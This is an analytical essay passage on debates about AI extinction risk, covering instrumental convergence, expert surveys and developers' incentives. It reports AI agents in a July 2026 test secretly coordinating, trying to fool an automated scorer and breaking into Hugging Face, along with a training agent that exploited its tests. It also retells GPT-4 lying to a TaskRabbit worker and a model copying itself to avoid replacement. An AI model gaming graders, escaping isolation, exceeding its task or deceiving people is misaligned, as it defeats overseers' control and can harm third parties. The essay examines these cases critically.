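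Turner, writing online as TurnTrout, later reviewed the exchange in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He often sided with Russell and Bengio but thought that everyone should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is a system's best plan, or that the system learns to seek it, given what they believed about its likely objectives. Russell had shown that power-seeking can happen in a world he designed, and LeCun had listed reasons to think that it won't happen in ours, but neither had estimated how likely it is.

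### Pinker and Aaronson

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), a post on the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson's blog, contains an essay by Pinker, a response by Aaronson and a rejoinder. Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He argued that the goal has to come from outside the system, so there are as many kinds of intelligence as there are goals and environments. He expected "just better and better gadgets" rather than an all-powerful superintelligence.

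Aaronson replied with a thought experiment about an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. If it knew the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. He thought that thousands of such minds working together would count as a "superintelligence" under any definition. Pinker objected that Einstein's brilliance did not extend to many subjects, including world government, and that the need for experiments would still limit the speed of science.

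Pinker and Aaronson argued well about whether superintelligence makes sense, but they largely left out motives. In his rejoinder, Pinker again mocked the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", though Aaronson's response hadn't suggested this. Neither man mentioned instrumental convergence in his posts.

Pinker takes attaining a goal to mean attaining several goals at once, since goals trade off against one another. He therefore finds it silly to imagine an AI that wreaks havoc while carrying out a single instruction, such as "cure cancer". On his view, a machine that ignores everything except its task isn't very intelligent.

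That may be a sensible way to use the word, but Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He anticipates the objection with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. Similarly, a machine that planned better than anyone in pursuit of one narrow aim would be dangerous even if it didn't fit Pinker's definition of intelligence.

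Melanie Mitchell objects that the machine in this argument isn't enough like a human, which is nearly the opposite of Pinker's worry that people imagine machines as too much like humans. She told Amanda Gefter, in Quanta Magazine, that if you ask a person for a cup of coffee, they don't try to accumulate all the world's resources and make sure that nobody can stop them.

A person fetching coffee is restrained by other goals, such as keeping friends and staying out of prison. Pinker explains that natural selection gave us many goals, including comfort, reputation and the well-being of loved ones. But he and LeCun also insist that machines did not go through natural selection. That premise implies that machines lack an urge to dominate, but also that they will lack these restraining goals unless they acquire them in some other way. Developers can try to train such restraints into a model, and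 a model may also pick some up from human writing.

### What the agents did in July 2026

LeCun also said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because developers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. This was fair at the time, but developers now run agents that work for days and change their plans when they get stuck.

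On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a round of tests using tens of thousands of these agents. Each had to exploit a flaw in a particular piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated their behaviour with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face.

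Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which OpenAI had not intended. According to METR, they were looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer, and they seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to find out how the scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, lists other reasons from the agents' written reasoning, such as finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining credentials. The agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

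OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents looking up answers online. Either way, the agents were cheating on a test, and the company reports a figure that supports this explanation. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. If the agents had simply liked breaking into things, they would have had no obvious reason to focus so heavily on tasks they couldn't complete legitimately.

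METR's conclusions about motives have limits. The investigators inferred the agents' reasons from text the agents wrote while working, which may not reveal everything that influenced them. There was so much text that the investigators relied heavily on other AI agents to read it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI did not pay METR for the assessment, but it gave METR free use of its models and could remove non-public information from the report.

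Still, this is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom described. The agents' goal was just to pass, and they sought information and access because these would help. OpenAI says that some agents began pursuing capabilities that might be "instrumentally useful to the collective". All of this can be explained without assuming the agents had human motives.

Some of the agents' behavior fits the theory less well. Some agents persuaded others to end their runs so that the group could learn how the scorer reacted. An agent with a strong urge to survive wouldn't volunteer for that. Bostrom's remark that software may not care about any one copy explains a little of this, but the volunteers were often helping agents with different tasks. Other agents took on goals that their peers suggested, whereas Bostrom would expect a capable agent to protect the goals it already has. Some looked at the message board,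 decided that the project was unethical and left.

The agents may also have learned this behavior in training rather than reasoned their way to it. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the system's limits had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had then reinforced them. A system rewarded for cheating may cheat out of something more like habit than strategy. This cause would differ from the one in Bostrom's argument, but it wouldn't involve a human urge to dominate either.

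OpenAI then built an evaluation to measure how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure while taking the same test. The company found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. We can't tell from that ratio how common the behaviour was to begin with, since a fall from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent is hundredfold, and so is one from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Still, the instructions and software seem to restrain the model rather well, and LeCun could take some comfort from that.

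However, OpenAI ran the July tests with reduced safeguards. It also wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning during these tests, although the company says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. LeCun asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes. OpenAI's staff aren't stupid. They had an ordinary reason, which was to see what the models could do, and they trusted the test environment to contain them.

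(OpenAI's account of the discovery differs from Jesse Singal's, in which Hugging Face had to tell the company. OpenAI says that its own monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July and that it connected this to Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.)

### Stories that leave out the prompt

Gefter gives sceptics good reason to distrust retellings of AI experiments. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences how GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, needed to get past a captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. It hired a man through TaskRabbit and, when the man asked whether it was a robot, claimed to have a vision impairment. In Harari's version, hiring the man sounds like GPT-4's idea.

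Gefter consulted transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the experiment. As she reports in Quanta Magazine, the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human, informed it that it already had a TaskRabbit account, and given it a false name and a credit card. When it lost track of the job, they reminded it what to do. Harari's version closely matched the one in GPT-4's system card, a document in which OpenAI described the model's training and failures, and the card left out the prompts and the help. (Describing such things accurately is evidently hard. Quanta later corrected its own account of how the humans had intervened.)

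Gefter found a similar gap in a story Hinton told at the Royal Institution in London in 2025. In his story, a chatbot copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers planned to replace it. Gefter traced the story to an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The researchers had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. They had also supplied a made-up company email that explained the planned shutdown and how the model might copy itself. Hinton told her that he had relied on a paragraph in a system card from Anthropic, so he may have had a different test in mind.

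These omissions matter a great deal if the claim is that machines "want to survive like we do", as Hinton put it. They matter less for instrumental convergence. Hinton gave Gefter a version of that argument too, saying that an agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals we gave it. To test that, researchers have to give the model a goal in the prompt and then see whether it protects itself.

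But how researchers give a model its goal affects what the result means. When they add that nothing else matters, they remove the competing aims that would restrain the model in ordinary use. When they explain how to escape, they do some of the planning for it. If the model then copies itself, the test shows that it can follow a strong hint, but shows very little about how often it would copy itself during an ordinary task, such as helping someone with a spreadsheet.

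The Hugging Face attack is harder to dismiss as staged. OpenAI had not assigned Hugging Face as a target, and some agents remarked in their reasoning that it was outside the task before attacking it anyway. The attack is less surprising than it would have been during an unrelated task, though, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack. OpenAI also describes a case from training in which the task wasn't hacking. An agent asked to recreate a piece of software found a flaw in the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward.

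### Whether it helps if the machine is imitating

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that rebel, so a model that schemes may be continuing a familiar story. Gefter compares chatbots to improvisers who accept whatever scene they are given and continue it. She thinks GPT-4 claimed a vision impairment because the internet is full of complaints about how hard captchas are for people who can't see well.

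This could be true of the style of the July agents. They called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", words common in science fiction. Their aim is harder to trace to a story. They broke into a company to find out how their test would be marked, while robots in films usually seek freedom, revenge or power.

Unintended behavior doesn't require language, either. OpenAI's report describes an older program that learned to play a boat-racing game and found that it could keep collecting the same targets for points without ever finishing the race. It learned this through practice with a badly chosen reward, not from stories.

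A model that misbehaves only through imitation can still do harm. It could empty a real bank account while playing a thief, which is why Mitchell worries about role-playing machines with access to people's money. But knowing the cause would help people predict and prevent the behaviour. A model that is acting out a story might stop when the scene no longer resembles one, and developers might help by removing such stories from its training data. Removing them wouldn't do much to change a model that has learned that cheating earns rewards.

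Imitation also weakens the argument that machines can't have human motives because they never evolved. Bostrom noted that an AI made by copying a human brain might inherit the person's motives. A language model learns instead from human writing, which includes a lot about jealousy, ambition and revenge. It might reproduce behaviour that goes with these motives without feeling them. In that case, someone who expects a chatbot to behave like an ambitious human could be anthropomorphising and still predict its behaviour correctly.

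### From a test to extinction

OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot" and says current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Extinction would require much more than breaking into computers. It would take a system with far greater abilities, safeguards that fail permanently, and a way past the constraints Michael Vermeer described.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the incident could change a reader's estimate of the risk of extinction. Suppose she had thought there was a 50 per cent chance that very capable systems would pursue their goals by harmful means nobody had asked for, and a 4 per cent chance that, if they did, everything else needed for extinction would follow. Her overall estimate would be 2 per cent. If the incident completely convinced her of the first point, her estimate would rise to 4 per cent. It could rise further only if she changed her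 mind about the second.

The incident gives her some reason to revise that figure too, but in both directions. The agents found previously unknown security flaws, divided up the work and kept going for days, which suggests that systems like them could overcome obstacles that a single program couldn't. But they wasted much of their effort. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and it didn't, so the attack could not have improved their marks. They also got in one another's way, and OpenAI stopped them.

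Most of the activity came from a single internal model running many times over, so the 700 attackers aren't 700 separate pieces of evidence, either. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model he names, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. OpenAI says the two models are comparable in scale. If they had similar opportunities, the difference would suggest that how developers train a model affects this behaviour at least as much as its size does.

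## Which experts count and what surveys of them find

Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun are both AI experts, but they disagreed about the risk from a hypothetical robot that fetches coffee. A reader who knows much less than either of them still has to decide whom to believe. She can't decide just by checking their reasoning, because she needs experts on questions where she can't reliably do that herself.

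The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up this problem in a 2001 paper, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* He thought a layperson could draw on five kinds of evidence:

1. The arguments each expert gives for their own view and against their rivals'.
2. How many other experts agree with them.
3. What people who can judge expertise think of them, including any qualifications they have awarded them.
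4. Their interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, while Michael Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, is more sceptical.

Goldman doesn't expect a layperson to follow every step of the experts' arguments. She can still notice whether one expert answers the other's objections, although a quick and confident debater may seem to be winning when he isn't. Hubinger's percentage, on its own, includes no argument for her to examine. Vermeer and his colleagues went through three routes to extinction one at a time, so she can look for a reply on each. But their study is about how hard it would be to kill everyone, and doesn't estimate how likely a machine is to try.

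Qualifications don't help her much in choosing which expert to trust. Hubinger leads a research team at Anthropic and Vermeer works at a well-known research institute, so people who can judge their work presumably think well of both. Choosing between the more famous experts is no easier, since Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award.

Hubinger's employer, Anthropic, sells AI and Vermeer's doesn't. That difference matters, but it isn't obvious whether a salary from Anthropic would raise or lower someone's estimate of the risk of extinction. Goldman uses an eclipse to show how a layperson can check an expert's track record, since someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether the sky goes dark when the astronomer said it would. Hubinger and Vermeer may have records on smaller predictions, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction correctly.

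That leaves agreement, which looks like the easiest kind of evidence to use because all the reader has to do is count.

### When ten experts count as one

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. A thousand followers may agree with him, but they would have agreed just as readily if he had been wrong. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence beyond his own opinion.

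This makes a large difference to the arithmetic. The earlier reader puts the chance of serious danger at 10 per cent and thinks an expert is three times as likely to give a warning if the danger is real as if it is not. If the experts reach their views independently, two warnings should raise her estimate to 50 per cent, three to 75 per cent and ten to more than 99.9 per cent. If nine of the ten picked up the view from the first and would have repeated it whether or not it was true, her estimate should rise only to 25 per cent.

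Most real experts fall somewhere between a follower who accepts a conclusion from someone else and a stranger who reaches it by a different route. A student who looks hard for mistakes in her professor's argument adds a check of her own, provided she would have rejected the argument if she had found one. Her agreement is stronger evidence than the follower's but weaker than the stranger's.

The people who backed Jacob Coxon in September 2026 were familiar with one another's ideas. Hubinger and Samuel Marks work for the company he had just left. Paul Christiano said he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which ran the GPT-4 captcha experiment. AI safety is a small field whose members tend to read the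 same papers and move between the same few employers.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda put it at 10 per cent or more, a level he considers absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews, though useful, are far from twelve independent opinions.

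Sceptics learn from one another too. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), a paper by an academic AI researcher, describes a 2017 meeting at Asilomar in California at which the academics were averse to speculating about the future. They had learned to prefer rigorous results to predictions because their field had been through several "AI winters", periods when it had a bad reputation for promising more than it could deliver. That lesson is sensible, but if a whole profession became reluctant to speculate because of the same embarrassment, its members' agreement is a weaker reason to be calm than it would be if they had each reached their views independently.

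The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest estimates, between 60 and 80 per cent, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg. Because the three share a field and a university, they probably did not reach such similar estimates independently. Their expertise in mathematics also may not qualify them to judge the risk of human extinction.

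### Expert in what?

Estimating the chance that AI kills everyone requires judging how AI systems work, how capable they will become, whether companies and governments would notice trouble in time to stop it, and whether an AI that nobody stopped could kill eight billion people. These questions call for different skills. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a vast amount of text. That would have taught him a lot about how models work, less about forecasting, and very little about how governments behave in an emergency or how a virus spreads.

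Nobody has much experience with the last question. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." These remarks are consistent if he meant only that the risk is neither negligible nor close to certain, but not if a listener takes his 10 per cent as the result of a calculation.

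Philip Ball complains in Prospect that people assume those who build AI know best about its dangers. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told him she was unhappy with "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". People in the industry are readily believed whether they promote AI or predict doom, while the media ignore its critics or label them sceptics. She thinks "many different kinds of expertise" are needed.

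Ball and Bender are right that knowing how to build a model doesn't make someone an authority on everything the model might do to the world. The critics' expertise is limited too. A linguist can say a good deal about whether a chatbot understands what it writes, but she is no better placed than Coxon to say whether an engineered virus could reach everyone on Earth. The cognitive scientist Ball quotes may well be right about why people mistakenly see consciousness in chatbots, but the arguments of Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom don't require a conscious machine.

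One reply to Ball is that the people who build AI systems see the failures first. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives this some support. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, which outsiders might never have heard about otherwise. But the same article says that the OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know about the break-in, so people who work closely with a system can still miss its failures if they aren't looking for them.

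Outsiders can also have access. METR's investigators, who don't work for OpenAI, could explain much of the attack once the company let them study what the agents had written. So the reader might reasonably give a developer's word extra weight on what current systems do until outsiders have the same access, but not on whether those systems could cause extinction.

### Three surveys

Surveying many researchers at least avoids relying on the few who appear on television. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run such surveys since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, its latest, came out in September 2026, although the researchers answered in December 2024. The detailed figures here come from a Hungarian account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

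Severin Field ran a much smaller survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London ran a larger one in June and July 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They wanted to know whether the most vocal people in the debate represent those who do AI research.

| Survey | Whom they invited | Invitations | Responses analysed | Response rate |
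|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts (figures from Portfolio) | People who published at six leading AI venues in 2023 | 19,874 | 1,580 | 10% |
| Field | Mostly authors of papers at one leading AI conference | 1,090 | 111 | About 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors who had posted AI papers online since 2020 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 7.6% |

(The 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the London survey. About 5.3 per cent of those invited finished it.)

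AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent. The mean was 18.3 per cent, because some people gave very high answers. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of 1,489 researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

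People often misreport this result. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, described the median view as roughly a 10 per cent chance that the technology "kills us all". But the survey question also covered futures in which people survive without power, and it set no ten-year deadline. The survey therefore doesn't confirm Hubinger's figure, although both are about 10 per cent. A researcher who expects any disaster to come in the next century, and people to survive it, could answer 10 per cent to AI Impacts and still put the chance of Hubinger's prediction close to zero.

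Researchers may well have become more worried in the year after the 2023 survey, but hardly twice as worried, even though the median rose from 5 to 10 per cent. That rise is partly an effect of rounding. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few of them change their minds. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, depending on how AI Impacts asked the question. A year later, 51 per cent did.

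Field asked 111 people how far they agreed with nine statements. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think that colleagues should take a danger seriously and that newspapers exaggerate it. A writer who quotes only one of the figures can therefore make the group sound either alarmed or dismissive.

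O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3.4 per cent mentioned existential risk. In the same survey, 87 per cent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

### Why so few mention extinction

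These surveys seem at first to disagree. In one, half the researchers put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10 per cent or more, while in the other hardly anyone brings it up.

Respondents to the London question were asked for only one worry, however. A driver may worry most about the cost of repairs and still think she has a substantial chance of a serious crash at some point in her life. Similarly, a researcher who thinks disinformation is certain and extinction is possible will probably write down disinformation, and his answer won't reveal what he thinks about extinction.

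The categories also make the 3 per cent figure look smaller. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0 per cent, along with advanced AI (2.0), unspecified worries about safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). An answer saying that humans would eventually lose their power to AI systems could go under disempowerment, although AI Impacts' question would have covered it. Together with the 3 per cent, these four categories add up to 12 per cent. This is an upper limit, since the team could put one answer in up to three categories and some of these answers had nothing to do with catastrophe. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story". Even 12 per cent would be a small minority, though, and smaller than the combined share for malicious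 use and misuse.

It is still rather odd that researchers don't mention extinction more often. A 10 per cent chance of eight billion deaths is equivalent to 800 million expected deaths, which one might expect to worry them more than chatbots' hallucinations. A sceptic could say that researchers don't really believe their own percentages, since they may never have considered the question before AI Impacts asked it, and 10 per cent is an easy answer to give without much thought.

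*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* offers some support for this. It says that some AI researchers, when asked, reply that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, "but otherwise seem to live their lives as before". However, people can sincerely believe dreadful things without dwelling on them. Most adults are certain they will die, for example, yet few would mention death if asked what worried them about getting older.

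Researchers can also be hopeful and worried at once. The website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The survey is small, so I would not put much weight on the exact figures, but larger surveys find the same mix of hope and worry.

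O'Donovan's team and AI Impacts surveyed different people several months apart, so nobody can tell how many of those who wrote "misinformation" would also have given extinction a 10 per cent chance. A better test would ask the same people both questions, with half answering the open question first.

### How the question affects the answer

O'Donovan and colleagues object to AI Impacts' whole approach. They say that asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

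That is fair to mention, but one could make a similar point about their own survey, whose authors include Jack Stilgoe, the critic of extinction talk whom Ball quotes. Researchers who thought extinction important asked about it directly, while others who thought it a distraction asked a question that made it compete with everything else. I don't think either team cheated. Each asked a reasonable question that happened to suit its own view, and a reader who saw only one survey would get a lopsided picture.

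AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* on the 2023 survey that it asked about outcomes like extinction in four different ways. The median answer was 5 per cent for three of the wordings and 10 per cent for the fourth, so the result doesn't depend on a single phrase. But all four asked for a probability, and the London team objects to asking for one at all.

Other questions in the survey were much more sensitive to wording. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the even-chance date was 2098. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

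Definitions matter just as much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts, who thought that 18 out of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. A loss of more than $100 billion or a million deaths could count as catastrophic. Both are far short of extinction, so the difference from AI Impacts' result is less alarming than it sounds. The experts also answered over three rounds, using the Delphi method, in which participants usually see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. This can help them correct mistakes, but it also means their final answers aren't independent.

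### Who answered, and who knew the words

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited to its survey didn't reply. The previous round had a 15 per cent response rate. When Grace (2024) announced its results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader objected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI may not have opened the survey.

Suppose, for example, that 300 out of 1,000 researchers worry about extinction. If 20 per cent of the worried researchers reply and only 6 per cent of the others do, the survey gets 60 worried answers and 42 unworried ones. It would find that 59 per cent of researchers are worried, when the true figure is 30 per cent. The response rate would be about 10 per cent, as in the real survey.

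The bias could also be in the other direction. People who find the subject silly may respond because they enjoy saying so. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. Nobody knows the size of either effect.

Selection matters even more for Field's best-known finding, that the people who know least about safety research worry least about catastrophe. He asked how well people knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence". Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. (He writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of it, which doesn't match the results.) Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can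 always just turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research, which is plausible. Someone who thinks the whole worry comes from *The Terminator* hasn't encountered Bostrom's argument, and might take the worry more seriously after reading it.

But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety. People who know that a trine is a 120-degree angle between two planets are presumably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but few of us would conclude that studying astrology shows it to be true. Astronomers think astrology isn't worth their time, so they don't learn the word, and some machine-learning researchers may feel the same way about "coherent extrapolated volition", another of the AI safety terms on the list.

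The link with overall concern is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. About ten of the 111 participants were safety researchers, most from a fellowship programme in which Field took part. They knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else. They could account for much of this small correlation, even if knowledge made no difference among the other hundred participants.

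Field also randomly assigned people to read one of four short passages, three of which were warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Everyone's opinions moved only slightly, and he found no significant difference in worry between those who read the warnings and those who read the article. This is only weak evidence against the idea that ignorance of the arguments explains the sceptics' views, since the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people completed that part of the survey.

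The most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. That is no better evidence for the reverse explanation a sceptic might offer, that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works.

### What agreement among researchers is worth

The surveys show that concern about extinction isn't confined to a fringe. In AI Impacts' survey, 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents, or about 760 researchers, put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. Nearly all of them had recently published at a leading AI venue. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation would have given a chance below 10 per cent, those 760 would still be close to 4 per cent of everyone invited.

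The fear is not confined to AI companies either. Seventy-seven per cent of the London team's respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and Karanam reports that existential risk came up about as often in academia as in industry. This counts against Ted Chiang's view, which blamed Silicon Valley companies, since most of these people don't work for them. It counts less against the claim that the fear comes from inherited stories, since professors have also seen films like *The Terminator*.

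None of this makes 10 per cent an accurate estimate. The followers of Goldman's guru would agree with him in a survey, but that wouldn't show he was right. AI researchers are far more critical than those followers, but they have all read the same news and many of the same arguments. Their forecasts of when machines will be able to do every task and when they will be able to do every job differ by half a century, so there is little reason to trust them to tell 10 per cent from 3 or 30 per cent on a much harder question. Omni reports that some of the Nordic researchers told Svenska Dagbladet that too little is known to give any estimate. They may be the best judges in the group, but a median leaves out people who don't give a number.

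## Whether developers' warnings serve their own interests

Unlike most of the researchers in those surveys, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei has AI to sell. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and investors valued the company at about $2 trillion. Amodei and six other co-founders own about 10 per cent of it, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the initial offering price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Two months before the listing, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay warning that people could lose control of AI and calling for the industry to slow down.

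It is natural to ask what developers gain from warning about their own products. Critics have suggested that such warnings advertise the product's power, win rules that keep out competitors, and distract people from harms AI is already doing. The same critic often makes all three accusations at once, but the accusations lead to different predictions.

### Danger as advertising

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that such warnings work as advertising. Like Richard Seymour, he thinks a technology seems more valuable if it could end civilisation. If AI can do that, Serazio writes, it "can surely handle some work emails".

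Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation post that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt", but Serazio agrees with Seymour that a sincere warning can still sell the product. Serazio's claim is mainly about the warnings' effect, so evidence that Coxon was sincere doesn't count against it.

If danger sells AI, though, we would expect developers to mention it in their adverts. Serazio has studied more than seventy AI commercials, and the themes he reports include efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In the adverts he describes, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and handles a eulogy. None of these examples concerns human extinction.

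If developers' warnings were a way to advertise AI's power, other companies that would gain from such advertising should be giving them too. Nvidia sells the chips AI runs on, yet Jensen Huang dismissed the danger while he ran the company. Yann LeCun dismissed it while he worked for Facebook, which also wanted people to be impressed by its AI.

A subtler version of the accusation, which avoids this problem, is that a developer might warn about AI in general so that customers will prefer the developer that seems most careful. The Associated Press suggests something like this in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News. It says the companies saw Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed money from investors.

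If the warnings are self-interested, they should get louder as a share sale approaches, and they did. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and a sincerely worried chief executive would also have spoken up after that. The timing therefore fits both explanations about equally well.

Of the developers' warnings, the one in Anthropic's IPO filing looks most like an advertisement. In it, Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. SpaceX, which listed its shares in June, used 38 pages to describe its risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

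But American law requires companies to tell investors about risks. A company whose chief executive has publicly said that AI might escape human control could expect lawsuits if it left that risk out of its filing and something went wrong. Sincere and insincere companies would both include it, so the filing is very weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders think or whether they are boasting.

### Rules that keep out competitors

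Economists use the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for an odd alliance behind the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it closed the shops that competed with them. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) applied the phrase to AI in an essay. His Baptists are people who spread what he considers a moral panic about AI, and his bootleggers are people who take advantage of it (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The Baptists can be completely sincere, and their sincerity probably helps the bootleggers.

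The bootleggers' method is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Suppose a new law makes every developer pay $20 million a year for safety audits. Anthropic, which has just raised more than $100 billion, could easily pay this, but a start-up with $30 million in the bank would have to close within two years.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* expects Amodei's proposals to have this effect. In his September essay he wrote that the most effective way to slow down is "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", and he asked for outside evaluators to work permanently inside each one. (A frontier company is one that builds the most capable models.)

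The American Conservative also objects to the likely evaluators. It says that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack and says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that Dario Amodei's associates would end up controlling all AI development in the United States. It quotes a reader's suggested title for his essay, *We Must Regulate My Competition*.

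If the reports are right, these are real conflicts of interest. But a law could deal with them by having the government choose and pay the evaluators. The conflicts are a reason to find different evaluators, but the evaluations should still go ahead.

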